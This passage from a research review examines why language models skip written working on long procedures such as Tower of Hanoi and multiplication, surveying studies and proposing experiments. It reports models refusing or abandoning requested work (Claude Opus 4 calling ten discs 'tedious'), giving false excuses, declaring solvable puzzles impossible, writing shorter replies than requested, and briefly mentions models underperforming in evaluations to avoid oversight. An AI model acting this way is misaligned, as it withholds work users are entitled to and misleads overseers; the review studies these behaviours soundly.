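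River Crossing may be a milder case. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do badly on it because larger examples are scarce on the web. But solutions for three pairs are easy to find under the puzzle's older names, such as "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". In informal tests, models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names instead of describing actors and agents. These results show that familiar text can affect which solution a model writes and whether it is right, but they don't measure how often it skips steps.

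### The same curve in multiplication

*Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic* (Dalton, 2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a small test of long multiplication. Dalton gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of numbers with the same number of digits and varied the limit on its reasoning tokens. As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped abruptly, and the model used more tokens at first, then far fewer. With a limit of 4,096, token use peaked at around 3,000.

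That limit could have been an obstacle for long numbers. If each single-digit product took ten tokens, the 400 products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers would take 4,000 tokens before any addition. When Dalton doubled the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose, even though the model still used fewer than 4,096 tokens. The size of the limit seems to have changed how the model worked, perhaps through some part of Anthropic's system that users can't see.

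The post doesn't give the number of trials, and the rise and fall was less regular at the highest limit, so it is modest evidence that the pattern in Apple's puzzles also occurs in multiplication. It also doesn't describe what the model wrote, so we can't tell whether the shorter replies contained guesses, estimates or unfinished multiplications.

### What the models wrote before they stopped

The most direct evidence of skipping comes from people who read the replies. A researcher who reran the Hanoi test in June 2025 described what Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 wrote, Goedecke published part of a DeepSeek-R1 transcript, and Lawsen quoted a reply that somebody had posted on Twitter:

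| Model | Discs | Remark | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 or more | The task needs too many tokens to do by hand | Gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves with no reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | "extremely tedious and error prone" | Refused |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | Generating the moves manually is "impossible" | Looked for a shortcut and failed |
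| DeepSeek-R1 | Fewer | The job will be tedious | Worked through the moves |
| Model in Lawsen's quotation | Not given | It will stop "to avoid making this too long" | Broke off the list |

These transcripts show that in at least some of the failures on large puzzles, the model never carried out the procedure that the prompt asked for. An automatic checker would record the list that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without reasoning as an ordinary attempt that failed at its first illegal move, so some of the early errors that Shojaee and colleagues found at nine or more discs could have come from lists like this. At eight discs, where the rerun didn't report the same behaviour, mistakes in carrying out the procedure are a more likely cause.

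Goedecke concludes that the models "don't want to" do the work because they were trained to reason, not to follow a fixed algorithm for thousands of steps. He also admits that nobody knows whether R1 could have finished the ten-disc puzzle if it had kept going. We therefore can't treat a refusal as evidence that the model was capable. He accepts another good objection from readers of his post, that the models failed other puzzles after far fewer steps, when there was no long list to avoid.

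We also can't estimate from the transcripts how often each kind of reply occurred, because striking refusals are more likely to get published than dull lists of moves. The rerun covered few models, and Goedecke had access only to R1's reasoning.

### What a stated reason proves

All three explanations that don't rely on missing ability predict such remarks, so reading the remarks as the model's own explanation doesn't show which of the three is right.

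A person faced with ten discs might write that listing the moves would be tedious and offer a program instead. In a commentary published by O'Reilly, a programmer says this about the 15-disc puzzle and adds the programmers' maxim that laziness is a virtue. A model trained on such text could learn both to offer a program and to call the listing tedious. But a model with a goal-like reluctance to do the work could use the same words to justify avoiding it. And if a full attempt would probably fail, a model that called it "error prone" would be predicting accurately.

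Nine discs take 511 moves, or about 5,110 tokens, which is 8% of the limit in Apple's test. The stated reason, "too many tokens", was therefore false unless the rerun used a much lower limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced a list, so length didn't stop it from answering. It left out the reasoning that might have made the list correct. R1's claim that 1,023 moves are impossible is equally doubtful if it refers to the space available for the answer.

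"Error prone" is a better reason. In Apple's results, models nearly always failed at ten discs, so a model that expected to fail was probably right. The remark is the best support for the cost judgement explanation in these transcripts. But people would give the same warning about ten discs, so a model could repeat it out of habit, without estimating its own error rate.

"Tedious" is different because it doesn't refer to accuracy or space. The word looks borrowed from people, who find repetition slow and unpleasant. This gives the imitation explanation some support, but only for the wording. R1 wrote that a smaller puzzle would be tedious and then worked through it, so calling a procedure tedious doesn't reliably lead to skipping it.

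A model can also report that a task is impossible when it has only failed to do it. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle with up to five pairs and a boat that holds three, without access to tools. After long and faulty reasoning, the model sometimes confidently concluded that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". When it could write and run code, it solved the same puzzles and one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. o4-mini made its claim of impossibility at the end of an attempt, whereas R1 made its claim near the beginning. A reader who saw only the final reply would struggle to tell whether a model had tried and failed or had not tried.

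Even a reason that is true and given at the right moment may not be why the model skipped the steps. Shojaee and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), among studies that found discrepancies between models' reasoning and their final answers. A model generates its stated reasons as it does any other text, and it can generate a suitable one whether or not that reason affected what it did. The remark about tokens would be much better evidence if the same model wrote out the moves whenever its token limit was larger and skipped them whenever it was smaller.

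### Newer tests

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. It again reports a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to models losing track of the position as errors build up. The reported pattern fits this explanation, in which the models lack the ability to complete the procedure, but skipping steps would also produce a collapse.

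*Circular Reasoning* (2026) prints part of a transcript from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek based on Qwen. The puzzle was a variant of Tower of Hanoi in which the number of moves for each disc followed the Fibonacci sequence, up to 2,584 moves for disc 18. The model calculated these numbers and wrote, "Hmm, that's a lot of moves!" It didn't refuse or settle for a quick answer. Instead, it questioned what the problem meant and began repeating the same long sentence. A model trying to save effort would have little reason to do this, so a remark about length isn't a reliable sign that a model is economising.

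*Lost in Context* (2026) sets out to measure such behaviour. Its prompts test for signs of "context anxiety" and for how much effort a model expects a task to take. In one task, Tower of Hanoi, the model has to give its reasoning and the full sequence of moves in separate parts of the reply, which makes it possible to see which part it shortens. In this format, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies in the 2025 rerun would have had almost no reasoning and a sequence of moves that looked complete.

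The tasks in *LEAD* (2026) make it easier to tell mistakes from skipped steps. The prompts give the best strategy for both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which avoids the problem with Apple's search algorithm, and the model must write each move and the position that follows. Choosing the wrong disc is a mistake in the move, while choosing the right disc but recording the wrong position means the model has lost track of the puzzle. If the positions stop partway through while the moves continue, the model has skipped the tracking. In another version, each prompt contains only the current position and asks for one move and the position that follows, so the model has no long list to write and no earlier mistakes to copy. Comparing the two versions at the same point in the same puzzle could show how much of a failure comes from the step itself and how much from the length of the text around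 it.

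## Whether models economise on effort as people do

Claude Opus 4 called a ten-disc puzzle tedious and refused to list the moves, as a bored person might. If models learned from people to save effort in this way, they should also save effort on other tasks where people do. Several studies are relevant to this prediction, although none uses long multiplication.

People have a reason to save effort that a model in pretraining lacks. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) argues that people constantly try to communicate with less effort, but that a neural network needs no extra effort to produce a longer message. Next-token training usually includes no penalty for length either. A base model should therefore be brief only where the text it learned from is brief, which may include places where the writers were saving effort.

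### Sums that invite an estimate

In *StreetMath*, Tseng, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models estimate in everyday situations where a rough answer is enough. They generated 1,000 multiple-choice problems about shopping totals, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. The questions used phrases such as "about how much", and the instructions encouraged estimation and discouraged exact calculation. Each problem offered the exact value, a good approximation within 20% of it, and two answers much further off. For a 20% tip on $61, the exact value is $12.20 and a good approximation is $12.

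The overall results were:

| Model | Exact | Good approximation | Further off | Unclassified | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 514 | 445 | 41 | 0 | 125 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 637 | 151 | 212 | 0 | 228 |
| Dream-7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 263 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 469 | 177 | 153 | 201 | 131 |
| Mamba-GPT-3B | 459 | 174 | 364 | 3 | 86 |

The figures for the two Qwen models are uncertain because the paper's breakdown by topic doesn't match its overall results. The breakdown adds up to 806 exact answers and 185 good approximations for the Instruct model, and to 362 and 229 for the Thinking model. According to the text, the Thinking model approximated better, which agrees with the breakdown but not with the overall results. In both sets of figures, every model gave more exact answers than good approximations.

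A model can choose the exact option without calculating it, because a rough estimate may happen to land closer to $12.20 than to $12. But Tseng and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning, and report that even when a model gave an approximation, it had typically worked out the exact value first and then rounded it. These models did more work than the prompt asked for instead of skipping steps.

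Tseng and colleagues conclude that the models do not save mental effort as people do, but they tested no people and relied on earlier psychology research for the comparison. People don't always choose the easier method either. The Dutch sixth graders, for instance, seldom used the shortcuts available to them.

The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers chose post-trained versions because the test required following instructions. Dream-7B, which gave only exact answers, is a diffusion model. It fills in text over repeated passes instead of predicting one token after another, so it is the least relevant of the five to an argument about next-word prediction.

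Exact work also takes very little extra effort on these problems. Calculating 20% of 61 instead of 20% of 60 adds perhaps a few tokens, so a model that weighs effort against benefit would have little reason to estimate. Such a model could calculate every tip exactly and still skip the 400 digit products in a 20-digit multiplication. The average token counts can't show how much an estimate would have saved, because they combine exact and approximate answers.

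The results may even be what imitation of text would produce. People often estimate a grocery bill in a shop without writing anything down, but written problems about discounts and sales tax are usually for lessons and usually have exact answers. A model that learned from those lessons would calculate exactly, even though their writers might estimate in the shop. Tseng and colleagues themselves suggest that the difference between models and people probably comes from training text. StreetMath therefore counts against the idea that models inherit human behaviour in general, but much less against the idea that they reproduce what people write.

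### Reasoning length and response times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared how long people took to respond to problems with how many tokens models used in reasoning about the same problems. The published version covers seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both people and models. Puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another were the most demanding for both.

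*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main correlations between human time and model tokens for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation within a kind of problem averaged 0.57, which means that each measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation across the seven kinds of problem was 0.97, but this rests on only seven points.

The pattern appears on other tasks too. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found it in three frontier models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the better explanation for events in short stories. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur controlled for length. The correlations between human and model effort then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3,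 an ordinary chat model told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, but its difference from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically reliable.

Even if problems rank the same by difficulty for models and people, that doesn't show that models learned to economise from people. Adding three numbers takes one more addition than adding two, so anyone who does the steps will need longer. Hu and Wang tested this kind of contrast on two versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, comparing addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The models produced more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. We would expect this from models that carry out the procedure, but two-digit sums leave very little to skip.

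The correlations are also a poor measure of how much work a model leaves out, because they can be high even when it leaves out a lot. If a model wrote exactly half of the steps on every problem, its token counts would still rise and fall with the length of the full procedure, and their correlation with human times would be unchanged.

Hu and Wang summarise other criticisms of the original study. One group of critics found that changing the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. Another critic argued that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical regularity and that they do not claim the algorithms are identical.

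### What models learn from imitating reasoning

One comparison gives some idea of what imitation teaches a model about effort. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1 with six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce R1's written reasoning. They also tested the instruction-following versions of those smaller models, which had not had this extra training. On six of the seven original tasks, the average correlations with human response times were:

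| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Instruction-following models told to think step by step | 0.53 |
| Models trained to reproduce R1's reasoning | 0.34 |

The imitators wrote at about the same length as R1 on average, but they did not learn which problems needed more reasoning. Relative to their accuracy, they used about 2.44 times as many tokens as the instruction-following models. Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces a human-like distribution of effort and that imitation does not transfer it.

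That conclusion is too strong for human text, because the imitators copied another model's reasoning. The instruction-following models also had a correlation of 0.53 without copying R1. The study calls those models "base models", but they had already been post-trained, so the results don't show how a true base model distributes effort. They do show that a model can copy the length of its examples without copying the judgement behind it. Similarly, a model trained on human text might learn to write short answers without learning when a short answer is good enough.

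### Attempts that fail

People and models could agree on which problems are hard but respond differently to those they can't solve. A person might give up after two minutes, while a model writes for pages and then gives a wrong answer. Wang (2026) looked for this difference in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* by reanalysing the data that De Varda and colleagues had released.

Wang's main test used the coloured-grid puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles and 1,637 attempts by six reasoning models. Simply comparing the average length of successes and failures would be misleading, because failures are more common on hard puzzles, which also take longer. Failed attempts could look slow overall even if people gave up quickly on each puzzle. Wang therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. In simplified form, the analysis was:

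log(length) = puzzle + solver + β × success + γ × success × model

The first two terms account for long puzzles and for slow or wordy solvers. *Success* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *model* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. β is the difference between correct and wrong answers for people, and β + γ is that difference for models.

Wang found that γ was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for models as for people (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). In separate analyses, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones at the same puzzle, while successful model attempts were about 24% shorter.

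Records of people's on-screen actions suggest that some of them gave up early. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the extra time on successful attempts fell by about half. Some people worked hard and still failed, so giving up early describes only part of the human pattern.

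The data don't identify the participants. Careful people might be both slower and more successful, which would produce the human result even if nobody gave up. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models at the same puzzle and can't show that a particular model writes more when it is about to fail.

The other tasks give less clear results. On short questions about physical and social situations, γ was −0.41, and the separate analyses of people and models found differences in the same directions as on the grids, although the human difference was not statistically significant. On Cortes, a set of questions about how things relate, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. A joint analysis of the 58 questions that both groups answered gave a γ of −0.97 and reversed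 the result for models. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to establish whether models persist on failed attempts.

Wang excluded arithmetic because the reasoning models got every problem right, which left no failures to compare. Arithmetic, the one task in the collection that resembles written multiplication, was therefore too easy to test whether models give up.

### Persistence and long procedures

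*OckBench* (2025) reports similar persistence on other hard problems. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as problems became harder. On problems the models rarely solved, token use varied widely and was often large. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model in the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right.

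These results are hard to reconcile with a general habit of saving effort, whether the model copied that habit from people or has a goal of avoiding long work. They also contrast with Apple's Tower of Hanoi results, in which models wrote less as already large puzzles got larger, possibly because the grid puzzles require a search for an unknown rule, while Hanoi has a familiar rule and a very long answer. Human text offers a ready-made way to cut the Hanoi answer short, but not to finish a new grid puzzle.

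How much DeepSeek-R1 writes can depend heavily on the task. It called listing the moves for ten discs "impossible", but The Decoder describes it writing more than 7,000 tokens on a checkerboard problem, many of them listing coordinates one by one. A person solved the same problem with a short argument about colours. R1 can evidently produce long, repetitive text, so response length alone can't be what makes it stop.

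But a model can keep writing without carrying out a procedure. Wang found that, at similar lengths, failed reasoning contained more expressions of doubt on the grid puzzles and more repeated phrases on Cortes. The studies therefore count against the idea that models simply inherit people's tendency to save effort, but they don't rule out imitation as the reason models leave out written working.

These studies also don't test a true base model. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that human-like intuitive errors appeared in earlier models and disappeared in ChatGPT. Post-training could likewise remove human-like skipping from a model that started with it, or introduce it in one that didn't. Tests of finished chatbots can't show whether the skipping was present before post-training.

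### The missing experiment

A better test would give people, base models and post-trained models the same multiplication problems, using numbers from one to 20 digits long. Each post-trained model should be built from one of the base models tested, so that differences between the two are due to post-training. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

As in the Dutch study that tested pupils twice, the people and the post-trained models would do two rounds. They could use any method in the free round but would have to write every row in the compulsory round. People should receive the same payment in both rounds. At two seconds per digit product, multiplying two 20-digit numbers would take a person more than 13 minutes before any addition, so each participant could do only a few of the longest problems.

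Half of the people should have only paper, and the other half should also have a calculator whose use the researchers can record. These records would help separate working that people left out of their writing from working they avoided doing. If a base model produces exact-looking but wrong numbers at the lengths where people switch to a calculator, that would suggest the working was left out.

Base models need a different procedure because they don't reliably follow instructions. Researchers could put each multiplication into several kinds of document, including an invoice and a lesson, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to a first row of working and to a bare product. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter and Jerzak, 2026) uses a similar method to compare the openings of several multiplication strategies. The models tested favoured splitting a number into parts, as in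 38 × 50 + 38 × 6, over column multiplication and over rounding with a correction. To study skipping, researchers could add a bare answer and a rough estimate to the options compared. The compulsory round would also need adapting, perhaps by starting the document with several complete rows.

The main results would favour different explanations:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Base models stop showing their working at about the same length as people, but can complete longer multiplications when the text calls for every row | Imitation |
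| Base models show their working at lengths where the post-trained models skip it | A habit acquired in post-training |
| Models stop showing their working at the length where compulsory working becomes unreliable | Missing ability or a sound cost judgement |

People in a laboratory may write more than they would publish, so researchers could not reject imitation just because a model differed from them. Researchers would also need to count the worked multiplications in the training corpus. If a base model matched the corpus but not the participants, the result would still support imitation.

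Having each model answer every problem many times would fill the gap in Wang's data. Wang also proposes randomly assigning attempts at the same problem to different token limits and asking for a final answer at the limit. For multiplication, this would show how much accuracy a model loses by stopping early. If its answers became much more accurate with more written working, but it usually stopped well before that point when free to choose, it would be unlikely that the model was stopping because it had soundly weighed effort against accuracy.

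Some of the data on models already exists. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures arithmetic accuracy at different lengths, with prompts that either ask for only an answer or allow free reasoning. But its breakdown by length combines the two kinds of prompt, and its main analyses exclude replies that were unfinished at the 2,048-token limit. At ten tokens per digit product, multiplying two 15-digit numbers would exceed that limit before any addition. An experiment on skipping would need a much higher limit and would have to keep the unfinished replies, since they could include the most complete attempts at the procedure.

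## Changing the prompt or the stakes to tell imitation from reluctance

A model that learned from human text to answer briefly and a model that acts to avoid long work can give the same reply to the same prompt. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the skipping changes with it.

Psychologists have a similar problem telling habit from goal-directed behaviour in animals and people. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) draws on the usual distinction, that goal-directed behaviour depends on its expected outcome and a habit is fairly insensitive to it. One standard test makes the outcome less valuable. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then let it eat as much as it likes. If it still presses the lever afterwards, it is probably acting out of habit.

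Skipping steps normally saves a model work. But suppose a prompt includes a warning that the user will repeat the question until the model has written every row. Skipping would then lead to more work, so a model with a goal-like reluctance should write the rows straight away, while one that skips out of habit should continue much as before.

Raising the stakes may not separate imitation from reluctance, because a copied habit can also respond to the prompt's wording. Any new sentence can shift how much weight the model gives to each type of document it might imitate. If the prompt mentions that the safety of a bridge depends on the product, it resembles an engineering report, and an imitator may show more working because such reports do. Researchers would need a control prompt that sounds just as serious but has nothing at stake, perhaps one about a bridge demolished years ago.

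The table gives the main predictions for a model that usually skips the working in a long multiplication. "Request for every step" means an explicit demand for each digit product, rather than a general request to show the working.

| Change | Missing ability | Imitation | Goal-like reluctance | Cost judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook frame | Perhaps more rows, but still a wrong answer | Much more working for short numbers, little more for very long ones | Little change | Little change |
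| Request for every step | Rows with mistakes in them | More working, especially after a worked example | A different way of skipping, such as invented rows | Full working if it fits and is reliable, otherwise an objection |
| Higher stake | No great gain in accuracy | A change only if the wording suggests another kind of document | More working, or skips that are harder to spot | More working where it improves accuracy |
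| Larger output limit | No change | No change, unless the prompt mentions the limit | Little change, perhaps with a new excuse | More working at lengths that now fit |
| Offered calculator | Correct answers | Use of the calculator where people would use one, with few rows | Use of the calculator whenever it saves work, even if the user still wants the rows | Use of the calculator, with rows only if they serve a purpose |

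The textbook frame is the best of these tests for imitation, and the larger limit is the best for testing whether the model judges the effort worthwhile. The calculator can reveal a lack of ability but doesn't separate imitation from reluctance well, because people with calculators don't write out the rows either. A calculator that accepted only one pair of digits at a time and required a sentence of explanation for each would work better. Using it would take longer than writing the rows, so a reluctant model should avoid it.

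### Blocking one shortcut at a time

If a reluctant model is prevented from skipping work in one way, it should skip it in another, and this prediction can be made fairly exact. Suppose a model's replies to a 20-digit multiplication are 30% refusals, 30% a few rows followed by "and so on", 20% bare answers and 20% full working (these figures are invented). If researchers make refusals impossible, a simple imitator should produce the other replies in the same proportions to one another as before, so full working rises to 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. A strongly reluctant model should replace the refusals with other ways of skipping the work, so full working stays at 20%.

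| Replies that researchers block | Full working from a simple imitator | Full working from a strongly reluctant model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Refusals | 29% | 20% |
| Refusals and "and so on" | 50% | 20% |
| Refusals, "and so on" and bare answers | 100% | 20%, with a new kind of skip in the rest |

A real imitator would fall somewhere between the columns, because human text contains many substitutes for "and so on". The best evidence of reluctance would be a skip that people seldom write and that appears only once the usual ones are unavailable. For example, the model might write every row but invent the numbers in the middle, where a reader is least likely to check.

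How researchers block refusals and abbreviations also matters, because a prompt that forbids them resembles the rules of a strict exam, which could itself make an imitator show more working. With an open model, researchers can instead set the probability of particular tokens to zero without changing the prompt.

The published experiments are less targeted than this. The earliest ones mainly distinguish a default from an inability.

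### Working that a small change brings out

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, made the phrase "Let's think step by step" famous. They put it at the start of the answer rather than in the question as an instruction, so the model had to continue as though it had already written those words. They then added the beginning of a concluding sentence, and the model supplied the final answer.

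| Test | Model | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, word problems with several steps | InstructGPT | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | InstructGPT | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiArith | PaLM 540B | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| SingleEq, simpler word problems | InstructGPT | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| AddSub, simpler word problems | InstructGPT | 72.2% | 69.6% |

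The network was the same in both conditions, so most of its MultiArith failures without the phrase can't be due to an inability to solve the problems in writing. The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, whose problems don't need several steps.

These figures are weaker evidence of what the models do by default. Without the phrase, the answer began with words such as "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which forced the model to give a number at once. The experiment therefore shows that five words are enough to get the model to write out its working, but it doesn't show that the model would have skipped the working given a free choice.

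The result is also mild evidence against reluctance. The phrase mentions no reward and doesn't shorten the work, so a reluctant model would have no reason to change. But the solutions took only a few lines, so there was little work to avoid.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, did not use the phrase. They gave base models a question in the form "Q: … A:" and started a separate answer with each of the ten most likely first tokens. The model then continued each answer with its most likely next token at every step.

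In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a man wants 16 glasses. The most likely reply from Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00". The reply with the tenth most likely opening began "We can calculate" and reached the correct answer, $64, after several lines of working.

Wang and Zhou needed a way to choose among the ten replies without knowing the right answer. They used the model's confidence in the tokens of its final answer:

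confidence = average of (probability of the most likely token − probability of the second most likely token)

This was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for the $64 that followed the working. When they examined 100 GSM8K questions by hand, the most confident of the ten replies contained working 88% of the time. The scores on the full GSM8K test were:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
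| Most likely reply | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Most common answer in ten random samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Most confident answer from ten different openings | 25.1% | 63.2% |

Random sampling helped little because the models tended so strongly to begin with a direct answer. Written working did appear among the less likely continuations, but the models rarely reached it unless the researchers forced a different opening. We would expect this if answering directly were a default, and it is hard to explain as an inability to write out the working.

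These were base models, so their tendency to answer directly must have come from pretraining. Wang and Zhou suggest that the models learned mostly from simple questions and so treat harder ones as simple too. This is a version of the imitation explanation, but they didn't test it by examining the training data. The "Q: … A:" format may also have contributed, because it resembles quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions, where short answers are normal.

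The method provides little evidence about very long procedures. Correct working was easy to find when a solution took one or two steps, but hard to find when it took three or more. In a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four. There is no sign that a base model would carry out a 400-step multiplication correctly if its response began with an unlikely first word.

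Post-training brings more of the hidden working into a model's default output. On GSM8K, the method raised the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B from 31.2% to 38.2%, a smaller gain than for the base model. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the approach to questions with free-form answers and reports improvements even for reasoning models, though choosing the best of several attempts could help those models for reasons unrelated to skipping.

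The fictional dialogues that helped GPT-3 with arithmetic in 2020 also changed the model's role. In one example from Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, the character was Lilly from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. A change of character shouldn't matter to a model that avoids work in every setting. But users share successes more readily than failures, and the dialogue gave GPT-3 room to write out the steps.

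### Using an ability inside a larger task

Everitt and colleagues asked a more general question, which is how much of its ability a model uses when a task requires several abilities at once. They call this goal-directedness and define it as:

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (achievable score − random score)

The achievable score is an estimate of how well the model would do if it used all the ability it shows on separate subtasks. A GD of 1 means the model reaches this score, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than choosing at random. A weak model can get a GD of 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

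In one task, each model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers separately tested how well each model could measure by having it estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a model that made the same estimation errors and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

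Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated model reaches 17.4 cm, and the real model reaches 16.8 cm. The real model's GD is then (16.8 − 15) ÷ (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

Like written multiplication, the task requires dull repetition for accuracy. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by 1 cm. Averaging four measurements halves this error, and averaging 16 halves it again.

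Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably measure them several times, and carried on without doing so. Its final towers were poor. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

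The models ranked in roughly the same order on three other tasks, which involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height. This consistency suggests a general tendency in each model, which could be goal-like reluctance. A longer conversation was usually not the main cause of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than they did on the whole task.

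The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation on the tower of two blocks. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed. This test is close to the "higher stake" row of the table, but the prompts changed only the tone, not the consequences. An imitator could respond in the same way, since careful work seldom follows a dismissive remark in human writing.

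Imitation could explain the measurements too. Someone describing how they built a tower would probably mention measuring each block once, while someone describing how they found an exact height would mention repeating the measurement. Everitt and colleagues raise another possibility, that developers trained the models to limit output length and finish tasks promptly. They compare this to how people and animals balance a task against saving energy.

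The metric can't distinguish between these accounts because it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A habit of measuring once, a rival goal of finishing early, and deliberate underperformance for some other purpose would all lower the score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) mentions research in which models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Those models would be pursuing a goal, but not the goal of avoiding long work.

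The same approach would work for multiplication. A model that gets each digit product right 99.9% of the time should get about 67% of 20-digit multiplications right, if its errors are independent. If it got only 20% right, its GD would be about 0.2 ÷ 0.67, or 0.3, since random guessing would score almost zero. Researchers could then have it write one row at a time in a single conversation. If accuracy rose to about 67%, the model already had the ability. Researchers could then check the original replies to see whether it had skipped rows or made more mistakes in them.

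### Replies shorter than the user requested

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured what they call laziness on requests with several parts. They asked models to explain five topics in quantum mechanics, list eight to ten problems in aligning AI with human values, and write a 1,000-word essay on the economics of climate change. Each model answered once by default and once with an extra instruction to be as detailed and long as possible.

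| Model | Request | Words by default | Words with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 |
| GPT-4o | Alignment problems | 299 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 |
| DeepSeek | Quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 |
| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 |

All the default replies left out something the prompt required. GPT-4o, for instance, listed five alignment problems and stopped. It could write a longer essay, since it produced 988 words when given the extra instruction.

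The comparison has several weaknesses. The extra instruction came with a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, so we can't attribute the difference to the instruction alone. In one case the reply became shorter. Ma and Liu scored completeness mainly by looking for expected keywords, and GPT-4o's list got 0.90 out of 1 despite containing only five of the eight items. There are only five pairs of replies, with no measure of how much the lengths vary between attempts.

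Ma and Liu suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to be brief, but this is a conjecture because they didn't compare models before and after such training. The models may also have simply overlooked items. Ma and Liu cite an experiment in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions only about 15% of the time, and did better when it could check and correct its reply. A model that had left out items to save effort would be less likely to put them back.

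GPT-4o wrote about 300 words by default for all three requests, even though one of them specified 1,000. This looks more like a habit than a decision, because a model weighing the effort of each request against its value would be unlikely to choose the same length each time. However, three replies are a very small sample, and a standard length for chat answers could have come from post-training as easily as from human text.

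### Hurrying as the context fills

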